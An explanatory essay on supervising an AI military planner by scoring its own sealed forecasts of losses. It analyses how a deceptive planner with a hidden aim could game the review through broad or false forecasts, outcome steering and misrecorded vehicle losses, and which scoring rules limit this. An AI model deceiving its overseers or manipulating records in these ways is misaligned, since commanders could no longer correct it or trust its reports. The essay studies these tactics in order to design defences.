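# How a deceptive AI planner could misreport the setbacks it expects, and whether scoring rules can keep it honest

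## Why judge an AI's plan by its own forecasts, and what could it gain by lying?

Forecast-based review is a proposed way for commanders to supervise a military plan that an artificial intelligence (AI) system has designed and that nobody on their staff can fully check. Before the operation starts, the AI system (the planner) records its probabilities for various losses, delays and gains on a few review dates. On each date, the commanders or staff officers who decide whether the plan continues (the reviewers) compare the results with the forecasts. If equipment losses are close to the forecast, the reviewers have some reason to let the plan continue. If the losses are very different, they have some reason to stop it.

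Judging an AI's plan by its own forecasts is a proposal, not an established military practice. No published study appears to examine exactly this, so the arguments for and against it have to draw on the theory of eliciting forecasts, the record of human organisations that were held accountable for their own forecasts, and experiments on current AI agents. The main worry is that the planner writes the forecasts itself. A deceptive planner here means one that knowingly reports forecasts it does not believe, to get something the reviewers would otherwise refuse.

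### The commander's problem

Companies already sell software that helps commanders plan. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) reviewed mostly American products and proposals and found vendors and officials suggesting AI for planning resupply, generating courses of action, and forecasting how likely a course of action is to succeed.

Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, look further ahead, to AI systems whose strategic judgement exceeds that of any human staff. They expect the most original plans to be the hardest for officers to understand. Asking the system to explain itself may not help, because it can produce a plausible and comforting story that has little to do with the computation behind the plan. Their example from today's AI is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Go masters first took the move for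 a mistake, but it turned out to be pivotal. A commander who receives such a plan can act on it without understanding it, or reject it and risk losing to an enemy who trusts its own AI more.

Hill and Blair compare this commander to William Tecumseh Sherman in 1863. Ulysses S. Grant, his superior, proposed to take Vicksburg by leaving his supply lines, marching between two enemy forces and attacking the city from the rear. Sherman predicted defeat but followed orders, and Vicksburg fell.

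The comparison fits the moment of approval best, since Sherman objected before the march began, while forecast-based review happens after a plan is under way. Midway through the march, someone judging Grant's army by the usual standards would have seen a force deep in enemy country without a safe line of retreat, and a blunder would have looked the same. An AI plan better than anything a human could devise may pass through a similar stage. A bad plan may too, as may a treacherous one, in which the planner uses the commander's forces for something the commander never agreed to. Sherman could at least rely on what he knew of Grant, but a commander has no such knowledge of an AI planner.

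Waiting for the final result doesn't fully settle whether the plan was good either, even if the commander has time to wait. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, points out that a failed plan may still have been the best one available, while a successful plan may rest on spurious correlations. Hill and Blair propose having several independently developed AI systems check one another. Forecast-based review tries to learn something useful from a single system by making it commit to forecasts in advance.

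### How the review would work

Judging a plan by its own forecasts relies mostly on ordinary military staff work. Armies have long estimated losses before battle. According to the Dupuy Institute, the US Army's 1941 manual for staff officers printed a table of estimated daily losses per 1,000 soldiers. US forces also assess operations as they unfold. ALSSA's *Operation Assessment* (2026), a manual shared by the US services, defines assessment as a continuous process that measures how effectively an operation is achieving its stated objectives. Commanders use such assessments to help decide whether to stay on the current course, switch to a prepared alternative, or rethink the campaign's design, according to a 2020 paper from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff.

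Forecast-based review would keep this cycle and add a yardstick, the planner's own probabilities. It would run as follows.

1. The planner submits its plan together with a trajectory forecast, meaning a set of probabilities for what the staff will observe at each checkpoint. A checkpoint is a date, fixed in advance, for comparing results with the forecast.
2. Someone other than the planner seals the forecast, so that the planner cannot revise it once results come in.
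3. The forces carry out the plan up to the first checkpoint.
4. The staff count what the forecast was about (vehicles lost, ground taken, days behind schedule) and compare the counts with the sealed probabilities.
5. The reviewers continue or stop the plan, and if they continue it, steps 3 to 5 repeat at the next checkpoint.

The forecasts have to be probabilities because war contains chance that no planner can remove. Probasco and colleagues illustrate this with a coin toss, which you can't predict even after any number of past tosses have confirmed that heads comes up half the time. They also report that few models of tactics or operations have ever been adequately validated, apart from those based on physics. The reviewers therefore probably have no trusted model of their own to compare with the planner's forecast on the first day, and have to wait for events to test it.

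Good and bad plans both produce setbacks, so a setback alone is weak evidence about a plan. A setback that falls within a narrow forecast is stronger evidence that the planner understood the operation, because a planner that had misjudged it would have needed luck to name the right figure. A planner with a hidden purpose may know what the losses will be, but if it reports them accurately, the reviewers may reject the plan, and if it understates them, the first checkpoint may expose the lie.

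One objection follows from Pfaff's view that standards such as validation scores and past reliability suit "puzzles", like classifying an enemy vehicle, much better than "mysteries", like predicting enemy intent. He also thinks plans normally adapt on contact with an enemy, so a plan that departs from its forecast may be working. This objection is partly answered by the fact that a planner can allow for its own likely adaptations when it sets its probabilities, and that a count of lost vehicles is much closer to a puzzle than enemy intent is. But an honest planner will still miss when the enemy does something nobody foresaw, so a missed forecast is grounds for suspicion but well short of proof.

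### A worked example

Suppose an operation lasts 30 days and uses 200 uncrewed vehicles, with checkpoints on days 10, 20 and 30. All the figures are invented. An honest planner with a sound plan expects to lose 20 vehicles by day 10. Its forecast is a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on 20 with a standard deviation of 5, which gives a roughly 95% chance of losing between 10 and 30 vehicles.

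Now suppose that a deceptive planner offers what looks like the same plan, but secretly intends to use some of the vehicles for its own purpose, such as pursuing an objective that the commanders have ruled out. This will bring losses by day 10 to about 40. Under the honest forecast, losses of 40 or more have a probability of about 1 in 30,000. If the deceptive planner copies that forecast and then loses 40 vehicles, it cannot believably blame bad luck, so it needs to submit a different forecast.

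### What the planner might want

Whether and how a planner misreports depends on the outcomes its training or design leads it to pursue.

A score-seeking planner wants only the best possible mark for the accuracy of its forecasts. Some real systems come close to this. *AlphaBet* (2026) presents language-model agents that learn to forecast events by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, and their reward comes from a formula that scores the forecast against the event. (Training on a score doesn't prove that the trained system cares about nothing else, but it is the natural place to start.)

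An approval-seeking planner tries to keep its plan going. It need not have a sinister purpose, since its training may have rewarded it whenever reviewers accepted its work. The approval prize is what the planner gains, as measured by its own objective, when reviewers let the plan continue. In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) study a reporter in this position, whose report earns one reward for accuracy and another for what it authorises. Only the accuracy reward is meant to encourage truthful reporting.

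A planner with a hidden aim wants something that the plan makes possible but the reviewers would forbid, such as using the vehicles in the example. It wants approval only as a means to that aim. Once it has used the vehicles, it may not care whether the reviewers stop the operation or what they think of its forecasts. It is therefore harder to deter than a planner that wants approval for its own sake.

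### Four ways to misreport

The possible misreports are easiest to see in the forecast for day 10.

- The planner can forecast too broadly. It keeps the centre at 20 losses but claims a standard deviation of 10. Losses of 40 or more now have a probability of about 1 in 44, which a reviewer might put down to a bad week. This is a broad forecast, one spread more widely than the planner's actual belief. Probasco and colleagues retell an ancient relative of it from Herodotus: the oracle told Croesus that if he attacked Persia he would destroy a great empire, and the prophecy came true when the empire he destroyed was his own.
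- It can forecast too pessimistically. An approval-seeking planner that expects 20 losses might forecast 30, so that an ordinary result looks like a success and a poor one looks like the plan on schedule. The planner with a hidden aim might forecast 40 and argue that the official mission demands it. Its figure is then accurate, and the lie is in the explanation, because the mission as described would cost only 20. The risk with either version is that the reviewers turn the plan down at the start.
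- It can forecast too optimistically, promising 20 losses while expecting 40. This gets the plan approved and leads to trouble on day 10. A planner that will have what it wants by day 9 has little reason to mind.
- It can make the forecast come true by outcome steering, which means acting on the operation, or on the record of it, so that results match. The planner forecasts 20 losses, holds back the risky missions until day 11, and has exactly 20 losses to show at the checkpoint. Or it logs wrecked vehicles as under repair.

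A forecast can also be wrong without being a lie. *AlphaBet* separates two sources of error. An information gap is the distance between the best forecast that the available evidence allows and the forecast justified by what the forecaster found. A reporting gap is the distance between that second forecast and the one the forecaster reports. Deception produces a reporting gap. The reviewers see only the report and the outcome, so they can't observe the two gaps separately, but they can try to choose a reward that gives the planner no reason to open a reporting gap.

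### Scoring rules that reward the truth

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. It is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probabilities it believes, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) writes $S(P,Q)$ for the score that a forecaster expects when it reports the distribution $P$ and believes $Q$. The rule is proper if $S(Q,Q) \ge S(P,Q)$ for every $P$ and $Q$, and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when $P = Q$.

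The best-known example comes from weather forecasting, and from a worry much like the reviewers'. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that forecasters could end up "hedging" or "playing the system", choosing whatever forecast would score well in place of what they expected to happen. He wanted a score that gave them no reason to. For a single yes-or-no event, let $r$ be the reported probability, and let $y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is then

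$$S(r,y) = -(r-y)^2 .$$

A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible forecast scores −1. (Brier's own version was a penalty, with low numbers best. It counted "rain" and "no rain" separately, so it ran from 0 to 2.)

To see why the truth does best, suppose that the planner believes the event has probability $q$ and reports $r$. With probability $q$ it scores $-(1-r)^2$, and with probability $1-q$ it scores $-r^2$. Its expected score is

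$$-q(1-r)^2-(1-q)r^2 \;=\; -q(1-q)-(r-q)^2 .$$

The first term on the right depends only on the planner's belief, so the report can't change it. The second term is minus the squared distance between the report and the belief. It is zero when $r = q$ and negative otherwise, so the planner does best only by reporting its true belief.

In the vehicle example, the honest planner estimates about a 30% chance of losing more than 22 vehicles by day 10. Reporting 30% gives it an expected score of −0.21. Reporting 10% or 50% gives −0.25, and reporting 0% gives −0.30.

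Some sensible-looking scoring formulas reward lying. Suppose the reviewers gave the planner a score equal to the probability it had assigned to what actually happened. A planner that believed an event had a 30% chance would expect to score 0.58 by telling the truth and 0.70 by declaring the event impossible, so it would do best by feigning certainty. Gneiting and Raftery show that the corresponding rule for continuous quantities, the linear score, is not proper despite its intuitive appeal.

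The same idea extends from single events to a whole distribution of losses. The continuous ranked probability score, which Gneiting and Raftery recommend for numerical quantities, adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold ("at most 15 lost", "at most 16 lost" and so on). Written as a penalty it comes out in the units of the thing forecast, in this case vehicles. The expected penalty is

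$$\mathbb{E}|X-Y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'| ,$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the reported distribution and $Y$ is a draw from what the planner believes. An honest planner with a standard deviation of 5 expects a penalty of 2.8 vehicles. Take the deceptive planner that believes losses will be around 40, give it the same standard deviation of 5, and let it report the honest planner's forecast of 20. Its expected penalty is 17.2. If it had reported its real belief it would have expected 2.8, exactly like the honest planner, because the score measures the forecast and takes no account of how many vehicles the plan loses.

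A score-seeking planner would therefore never tell this lie. The other planners will tell it if they value what they gain from it more than the 14.4 vehicles' worth of score they lose.

### The two assumptions

The argument for honesty rests on two assumptions, and both are easy to miss because the algebra uses them silently.

The first is that the score $S(r,y)$ is the planner's whole payoff, as it was in the derivation above. If the report also determines whether the plan continues, the payoff has a second term, and the best report may differ from $q$. Lovén and Tarkoma study this case in detail.

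The second assumption is that the forecaster cannot influence the outcome. The derivation treated $q$ as fixed, whatever the planner reported or did. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, point out that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956. Most later work on scoring rules has kept it. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI whose prediction of a bank run leads readers to withdraw their money. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, finds that when forecasts have effects like this, a proper scoring rule can give the forecaster a reason to manipulate the world.

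A military planner under forecast-based review violates both assumptions, because its forecasts help determine whether its plan is approved and it designed the operation it is forecasting. So the guarantee of honesty doesn't automatically carry over from weather forecasting, where the forecaster can't affect whether it rains. How much of the guarantee still holds depends on how much the planner gains from approval and how much control it has over events and the record.

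### Calibration and sharpness

Two further terms describe how good a set of forecasts is. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies over many forecasts: of all the events to which a forecaster gives 30%, about 30% should happen. Brier checked this on 85 forecasts of rain and found the forecasters overconfident. When they put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained about half the time. (Lovén and Tarkoma use the word differently, for a report that matches the reporter's own belief.)

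Sharpness is how narrowly a forecast concentrates its probability. A forecast of 20 losses with a standard deviation of 5 is sharper than one with a standard deviation of 10. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. A weather office that announced the long-run average chance of rain every morning would be calibrated but of little use to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Gneiting and Raftery describe the goal of forecasting as the greatest sharpness that calibration allows. A proper score takes account of both. In Brier's example, it rained on three of ten occasions, and the forecaster's penalty was 0.19 on the original scale. Saying 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated but would have brought a penalty of 0.42.

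Reviewers need many outcomes to check calibration, and a 30-day operation has only three checkpoints. Sharpness depends on the forecast alone, so they can measure it as soon as the planner files one. They can see that the standard deviation is 10, but they have no direct way to tell whether the planner is really that unsure.

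## Can a planner forecast losses so broadly that no failure counts against it?

It can if the reviewers check only whether losses fell inside the forecast range. Suppose they ask the planner for a range that it thinks has an 80% chance of containing the losses by day 10, and let the plan continue if the losses fall inside that range. The deceptive planner in the running example expects to lose 40 vehicles, with a standard deviation of 5. Its honest 80% range is 33.6 to 46.4, which leaves a one-in-five chance of a miss. If it reports 0 to 60 instead, the chance of a miss drops to about 3 in 100,000. Since the operation has 200 vehicles, a range of 0 to 200 can't miss.

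A planner with a sound plan and nothing to hide also has a reason to widen its ranges if it aims to keep that plan in use. If results at the three checkpoints are independent, honest 80% ranges will miss at least once about half the time ($1-0.8^3 = 0.49$).

Gneiting and Raftery found the same effect in real weather data. They took 16,015 forecasts of sea-level pressure over the Pacific Northwest, multiplied the spread of each forecast by an inflation factor, and counted how often the pressure fell inside the resulting range. The share of hits kept rising as they raised the factor, so a forecaster scored only on hits would have had no reason to stop widening the ranges.

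Requiring a hit rate of exactly 80% doesn't fix this. Over a long series, a planner could report 0 to 200 in four forecasts out of five and a range that is sure to miss in the fifth. It would meet the requirement, but reviewers would learn nothing from its ranges.

### Putting a price on width

Deducting points for a wide range and adding a fixed bonus for a hit discourages broad forecasts, but it can also make an uncertain planner look certain. Suppose the rule deducts one point per vehicle of width and adds 30 points for a hit. A planner with a standard deviation of 5 vehicles does best with a range about 13 vehicles wide, close to its honest 80% range. If the standard deviation is 15, any range loses more points for its width than it can expect to gain from the bonus, so the planner does best by naming a single figure, which makes it look more certain than the better-informed planner.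 Gneiting and Raftery describe a similar paradox, credited to J. O. Berger, in which a misguided estimate that shrinks to a single point when uncertainty is greatest outscores the standard statistical interval.

They recommend the interval score instead, an idea they trace to Dunsmore (1968) and Winkler (1972). It also charges for width, but the penalty for a miss grows with the size of the miss. For an 80% range from $l$ to $u$ and an outcome $x$, written as a penalty so that lower is better, it is

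$$(u-l) \;+\; 10\,\max(l-x,\,0) \;+\; 10\,\max(x-u,\,0).$$

The planner loses one point for each vehicle of width in its range and ten points for each vehicle by which the outcome falls outside it. This multiplier is $2/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the share of the probability the range is meant to leave out, so it is 10 for an 80% range, 4 for a 50% range and 20 for a 90% range.

This rule is proper because the planner minimizes its expected penalty by reporting its honest 80% range. Raising the top of the range by one vehicle is certain to add one point to the penalty, but it removes about ten points whenever losses exceed the old limit. Raising the limit therefore lowers the expected penalty if the planner believes the chance of exceeding it is above 10%, and lowering the limit does so if that chance is below 10%. The best upper limit is the figure that the planner believes losses have a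 10% chance of exceeding. By the same argument, the best lower limit is the figure that it believes losses have a 10% chance of falling below, which leaves an 80% chance that losses fall within the range.

In a 1995 paper on a forecasting contest, Hamill and Wilks used an equivalent score for 50% ranges and noted that "a strategy for gaming" it was not obvious. Gneiting and Raftery attribute this to the score being proper. In their pressure data, widening the ranges improved the score only up to a factor of 1.56 for 50% ranges and 1.72 for 90% ranges, even though widening them further kept raising the hit rate.

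One of their simulations shows that the score can separate methods with similar hit rates. It compared three ways of setting 95% ranges for an artificial series whose uncertainty changed from step to step, with 100,000 ranges each. All three hit about 95% of the time. The method that used the correct limits for each step had an average penalty of 9.55, while the one that used the same wide range at every step averaged 16.09. The third method averaged 10.64. It would have won on hits and average width alone, because its ranges were the narrowest on average, but they shrank to a single point just when uncertainty was highest.

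The interval score uses only two limits from a planner's forecast, so two planners with the same limits have the same best report even if they disagree about how losses are distributed between and beyond those limits. Reviewers who care about the chance of a disaster far above the upper limit need to score the whole distribution or ask separately about the disaster.

### A broad lie costs less than a confident one

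Now let the deceptive planner, which still expects about 40 losses, choose among four reports.

| Reported 80% range | Cost of width | Expected cost of misses | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33.6 to 46.4 (honest) | 12.8 | 4.7 | 17.5 |
| 13.6 to 46.4 (stretched) | 32.8 | 2.4 | 35.2 |
| 0 to 60 (very broad) | 60.0 | 0.0 | 60.0 |
| 13.6 to 26.4 (falsely narrow) | 12.8 | 136.0 | 148.8 |

The falsely narrow range is the honest forecast for the sound plan. A planner that copies it will probably miss the outcome by about 14 vehicles, with a penalty of ten points for each. The range of 0 to 60 is also penalized for its breadth. Its penalty is more than three times that of the truthful range, but less than half that of the falsely narrow one.

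The planner doesn't need to go as far as 60, either. The stretched range runs from the bottom of the sound plan's range to the top of the planner's own. It includes both the roughly 20 losses that reviewers expect and the 40 that the planner really expects. This scores about 18 points worse than the truth, while the confident lie scores about 131 points worse.

Asking for a median as well makes it harder to present the stretched range as honest. The median is the figure that the planner thinks losses are equally likely to exceed or fall short of. A penalty of one point for each vehicle of error is a proper score for it. If the deceptive planner claims a median of 20, it expects a penalty of 20 points, compared with 4 if it reports its true median. The total expected penalty is then about 55 points for the stretched range and false median, and about 21.5 for honest answers to both questions.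 The confident lie would bring a penalty of about 169, so the three options rank in the same order as before.

It also survives a change of scoring rule. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. It applies to the whole distribution, and its unit is the nat. If the planner believes in a bell curve with mean 40 and standard deviation 5 but reports one with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the lie costs it on average

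$$\ln\frac{s}{5} \;+\; \frac{5^2+(40-m)^2}{2s^2} \;-\; \frac12$$

nats compared with the truth. (Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence.) Reporting a mean of 20 with a standard deviation of 5 costs 8 nats, which means that the forecast typically gives the outcome about 3,000 times less probability than the planner's real belief does. Reporting a mean of 20 with a standard deviation of 20 costs 1.4 nats, a factor of about four.

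The formula has an awkward consequence for the reviewers, because a planner that reports the false mean of 20 can lower its expected penalty by also reporting a spread wide enough to cover the error. Among bell curves centred on 20, the expected penalty is smallest when the standard deviation is $\sqrt{5^2+20^2}$, or about 20.6, so the broad lie's standard deviation of 20 is nearly the best choice for that mean. The truth still has the smallest expected penalty overall.

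How strongly it does so depends on the rule. Under the continuous ranked probability score, the confident lie costs 14.4 vehicles' worth of score, as before, and the broad lie about 9.5, so breadth saves the liar about a third of the cost. Under the logarithmic score it saves more than four-fifths. Gneiting and Raftery warn that the logarithmic score is harsh on events to which the forecast gave a low probability, and in their pressure data it favoured an inflation factor of 2.41, against 1.62 for the continuous ranked probability score. If the reviewers scaled a logarithmic score so that it only just deterred the confident lie, the broad one would still look cheap. (Whether any of these costs outweighs what the planner gains from approval is a separate matter, taken up later.)

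### Two meanings of hedging

Forecasters call this hedging, but they use the word in two ways. The meteorologists Wilson and Ebert start from the everyday meaning, in which to hedge is to avoid a definite commitment, so a hedged forecast lacks sharpness. They contrast this with a 1967 note by Allan Murphy and Edward Epstein, which says that forecasters hedge whenever their forecast differs from their judgement. Someone who believes that an event has a 50% chance and announces 20% has hedged in this second sense, even though 20% sounds more definite.

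Murphy and Epstein's definition of hedging is more useful here because it depends on whether the planner misreports what it believes, regardless of how wide a range it gives. The deceptive planner hedges just as much when it reports 13.6 to 26.4 as when it reports 0 to 60. An honest planner that is unsure can report a wide range without hedging.

Reviewers can therefore cause hedging by forbidding broad forecasts. Wilson and Ebert point out that a forecaster who must say a plain yes or no about uncertain weather will almost always be hedging in Murphy and Epstein's sense, since nobody is that sure. They add that forecasters often score better when they avoid extreme probabilities, because they are then free to report what they believe. A cap on the width of loss forecasts would work like the forced yes or no. It would rule out the range of 0 to 60, but it would also make an honest, uncertain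 planner claim knowledge it doesn't have.

### What honest ranges looked like in Denver

Murphy and Winkler (1974), in *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting*, tested whether forecasters can state honest ranges narrow enough to be useful. Four forecasters at the National Weather Service office in Denver, who had 26 years of experience on average, forecast the city's high and low temperatures while on ordinary duty between August 1972 and March 1973.

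Two of the forecasters gave temperature ranges with fixed probabilities. They first named a median, then split the temperatures on each side into two equally likely parts, and split the outer parts again. This gave a 50% range and a 75% range. Over 132 forecasts, the temperature fell inside the 50% ranges 45.5% of the time and inside the 75% ranges 73.5% of the time, so the stated probabilities were close to the observed frequencies.

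The ranges were also fairly narrow, so the forecasters' good hit rate didn't come from making them wide. The 50% ranges averaged 6.2°F and the 75% ranges 11.7°F. Ranges based only on the previous five years' temperatures for the month would have averaged 14.8°F and 24.2°F.

The other two forecasters instead took ranges 5°F and 9°F wide, centred on their median, and stated a probability for each. On average they gave the narrower ranges 60% and the wider ones 80%, but the temperature fell inside only 46% and 66% of the time. Murphy and Winkler caution against generalising from four people, and some of the contrast may reflect differences between the forecasters, since different people did the two tasks. Still, the contrast favours asking a planner for limits at a fixed probability over asking how confident it is in limits someone else chose.

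Even the better ranges only imperfectly reflected how hard each forecast was. Murphy and Winkler expected wide ranges to go with large errors but found only a weak link. The forecasters also widened their 50% ranges by only a quarter of a degree when forecasting 24 hours ahead instead of 12, and at 24 hours just 39% of temperatures fell inside them. Honest experts can misjudge their own uncertainty, so an odd width is poor evidence of a lie. But none of the four forecasters needed anyone to approve a plan, so the experiment is weak evidence of what forecasters do when a broad range would protect them.

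### Why a wide range proves nothing by itself

An honest planner could also report the stretched range of 13.6 to 46.4. If its vehicles had to cross air defences that nobody had faced before, it might expect 30 losses with a standard deviation of 12.8, which gives the same 80% range. The reviewers would then see identical reports from the two planners.

The score won't reveal the deception either, because the deceptive planner expects a lower penalty than an honest planner would for the same report. The honest planner expects a penalty of about 45, since it thinks losses may well fall outside the range. The deceptive planner expects about 35, since it has a more precise forecast than it reports and has placed the range safely around the likely result. A hit rate well above 80% would reveal the deception, but only over many operations.

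So the reviewers need to estimate how uncertain a planner ought to be. Weather forecasters use a baseline forecast for this, usually the long-run record for the place and season. In the Denver experiment, ranges based on the record were more than twice as wide as the forecasters' ranges, and the difference showed how much the forecasters knew beyond the record. For a military plan, the baseline could be the distribution of losses in comparable past operations.

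Suppose that such records give an 80% range of 5 to 55 vehicles, and that 40 are lost. The baseline's penalty is then 50. The honest range of 33.6 to 46.4 beats it by about 37 points, while the range of 0 to 60 does worse by 10. A planner that reports 0 to 60 is claiming to know less about its own operation than anyone with access to those records, and reviewers can see that before the operation begins. The stretched range still beats the baseline by 17 points, so the comparison limits how broad a dishonest range can be but doesn't rule out dishonest ranges altogether.

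The reviewers should use the difference between the two scores, not their ratio. The baseline's score doesn't depend on anything the planner reports, so subtracting it leaves the planner's best report unchanged. Meteorologists often use a ratio called a skill score, which measures how much of the gap between the baseline and a perfect forecast the forecaster has closed. Gneiting and Raftery warn that such ratios are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. They cite Murphy's 1973 result that the benefit of hedging fades as the number of independent forecasts grows, but three checkpoints are too few to rely on that. Jolliffe and Stephenson's *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* explains that the skill score based on the Brier score stays proper if its baseline is a constant taken from separate data. If the baseline comes from the same outcomes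 used to judge the forecaster, the skill score is proper only in the limit of many forecasts. Either way, it is safest to fix the baseline before the operation begins.

Choosing the baseline is harder. Jolliffe and Stephenson conclude that proper scores for yes-or-no events provide no unique absolute benchmark of skill, because different uninformed forecasts get different scores, and a forecaster can look skilful against one but not another. They suggest requiring a forecaster to beat the best of the uninformed forecasts. A military staff has a further difficulty, because the case for using an AI planner is that it may find plans unlike any in the archive. An unusual plan may deserve a wider range of losses than history suggests, so a deceptive planner can always defend a wide range by claiming that its plan is unusual.

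The reviewers can act on a broad forecast without deciding whether it is a lie. Wilks argues in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts* that a forecast has economic value only if it leads to different decisions than the baseline would. In his simplest case, someone can pay a cost $C$ to avoid a possible loss $L$, and should pay whenever the probability of the loss exceeds $C/L$. Suppose that losing more than 35 vehicles would be four times as bad as calling the plan off, so that the reviewers should refuse any plan with more than a 25% chance of losing that many. If the 5-to-55 baseline is a bell curve, it gives a chance of about 40%, and the reviewers would refuse. The forecast for the sound plan, centred on 20 with a standard deviation of 5, gives a chance of about 0.1%, and they would approve.

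The stretched range, read as a bell curve, puts the chance of heavy losses at about 35%, so the reviewers would refuse the plan, as they would have done with no forecast. A forecast that makes heavy losses unsurprising has to give them a substantial probability, and the reviewers can reject the plan on that basis before it starts. They would also refuse the honest planner facing unfamiliar air defences, which is a real drawback if its plan was good. If the reviewers would tolerate a 50% chance of such losses, they would approve the plan on the baseline alone, and the planner could still use the broad forecast to excuse the result on day 10.

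## What must a forecast of a whole campaign specify to be testable?

A testable forecast must specify what the staff will count, on which dates and from which records. It must also give a single probability to each result they might find, including each sequence of results across the checkpoints. Otherwise the planner can wait for the results and then decide what its forecast meant. For example, if the deceptive planner expects to lose about 40 vehicles by day 10, it could file a forecast that almost any result would fit: "Losses in the opening phase will probably be moderate, with a 10% to 60% chance of serious losses, unless the enemy reinforces."

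### Repairing a vague forecast

"Moderate" and "serious" have no boundaries, so the planner can apply either word to a loss of 40 vehicles. Gneiting and Raftery define scores for a finite list of mutually exclusive outcomes whose probabilities add up to 1. For day 10, the list might be 0 to 15 vehicles lost, 16 to 25, 26 to 35, and 36 or more. The honest planner with the sound plan gives these ranges probabilities of 18.4%, 68.0%, 13.5% and 0.1%. The deceptive planner believes the probabilities are 0.0%, 0.2%, 18.2% and 81.6%.

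The events don't overlap, so 40 losses can only count as "36 or more". They also cover every case, so the planner can't leave out the result it expects. The probabilities add up to 100%, so if the planner moves probability to "36 or more" to protect itself, it has to take that probability from the more reassuring events.

A forecast of losses must specify the date and hour at which counting stops. If it covers only "the opening phase", a planner that has lost 40 vehicles by day 10 can say that the phase ended on day 6, when it had lost only 20. Forecasts of success need dates too, because without a deadline, a prediction that the enemy will withdraw can never be proved wrong.

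The forecast must also specify its data source. Of 40 missing vehicles, 18 might be destroyed, 12 under repair and 10 out of contact, and a planner that predicted about 20 losses could count only the 18 destroyed. The forecast should therefore specify which register will be used, what "lost" means (for example, unable to move under its own power at noon on day 10), and when the register closes to late reports. Keeping the register accurate is a separate problem.

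The escape clause "unless the enemy reinforces" is useful to a deceptive planner because enemies nearly always move some troops. But an honest planner may have good reason to expect heavier losses if reinforcements arrive, so reviewers shouldn't forbid it to mention them. They can instead require the planner to define reinforcement (say, another brigade in the sector by day 8, according to a named intelligence report), give its probability, and forecast losses with and without it. The reviewers can then score the forecast whether or not reinforcements arrive. A planner that would lose 40 vehicles either way has to say so or risk a bad score in whichever case occurs.

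That leaves the "10% to 60% chance", which is harder to repair.

### Why a fixed score can't reward an honest range of probabilities

A forecast is imprecise if it gives a range of probabilities for an event. A forecast that is merely broad might spread its probability over anything from 0 to 60 losses, but it still gives each event one probability. With an imprecise forecast, the planner can later point to whichever end of the range looks better. The range may still be honest, since a planner that knows little about a new air defence system may have no grounds for choosing 10% over 60%.

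A planner whose beliefs span a range of probabilities has no single expected score to maximize. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) therefore calls a scoring rule proper if reporting the honest range does at least as well as any other report at every probability inside that range. The paper proves that if the planner and the reviewers don't communicate beforehand, any proper rule has to give every report the same score, so it can't reward the planner for reporting its range truthfully.

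The proof is short for a single yes-or-no event. Let $D(p)$ be the expected score for reporting "0% to 100%" minus the expected score for reporting "10% to 60%", when the event's true probability is $p$.

1. A planner that knows nothing about the event would honestly report "0% to 100%". A proper rule must make this at least as good as any other report at every probability, so $D(p) \ge 0$ for every $p$.
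2. A planner that believes "10% to 60%" must do at least as well by saying so, which means that $D(p) \le 0$ for every $p$ between 10% and 60%. Together with step 1, this makes $D(p)$ zero throughout that range.
3. An expected score is a straight line in $p$, because it is $p$ times the score if the event happens plus $1-p$ times the score if it doesn't. A straight line that is zero from 10% to 60% is zero everywhere, so the two reports earn the same score whatever happens.

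The argument works for any other range. It also works for a single probability such as 30%, because a straight line that touches zero at 30% and never goes below it must be flat. (A rule can still penalize a wrong report of exactly 0% or 100%.) So claiming to know nothing scores as well as a careful forecast, and the score gives the planner no reason to be informative.

### Keeping the planner guessing

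The proof depends on the planner having no way to weigh one end of its range against the other. Singh and colleagues therefore let the decision-maker supply a rule for doing so. The reviewers could announce, for example, that they will act on the midpoint of any range, or on its worst end. They then pay the planner a fixed fee plus a share of whatever their decision turns out to be worth. This gives the planner no reason to lie, but sometimes it also has no reason to report its full range. If the reviewers always use the midpoint, "10% to 60%" and a plain "35%" lead to the same decision and the same reward.

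Their remedy is to announce only the odds with which the reviewers will choose among different ways of combining the range, and to make the choice at random after the planner has reported. The reviewers might draw a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, all values being equally likely, and act on

$$\lambda \times \text{(low end)} + (1-\lambda) \times \text{(high end)} .$$

The planner now has to get both ends right, because either could matter.

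The planner now loses reward for being vague. To see how much, suppose that the reward works out as the Brier score of the probability the reviewers end up using. A planner that believes "10% to 60%" and reports 35% loses about 0.02 on average compared with the truth. The deceptive planner is 99.8% sure of losing more than 25 vehicles. It loses about 0.33 if it reports "0% to 100%", and about 0.74 if it copies the sound plan's figure of 13.6%.

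The result formally requires that every weight has some chance of being drawn, and that each possible belief has its own uniquely best decision. A simple choice between continuing and stopping fails the second condition. If the reviewers stop whenever the chance of heavy losses exceeds 25%, they will continue after a report of "1% to 20%" and after one of "5% to 10%", whatever weight they draw, so the planner has no reason to report the true range. They would need a graded decision, such as how many vehicles to hold in reserve. The planner must also evaluate its own uncertainty using the weights the reviewers announce, which is a substantial assumption about an AI system. If the decision is real, a random draw also determines how cautious the commanders will be, which few of them would accept.

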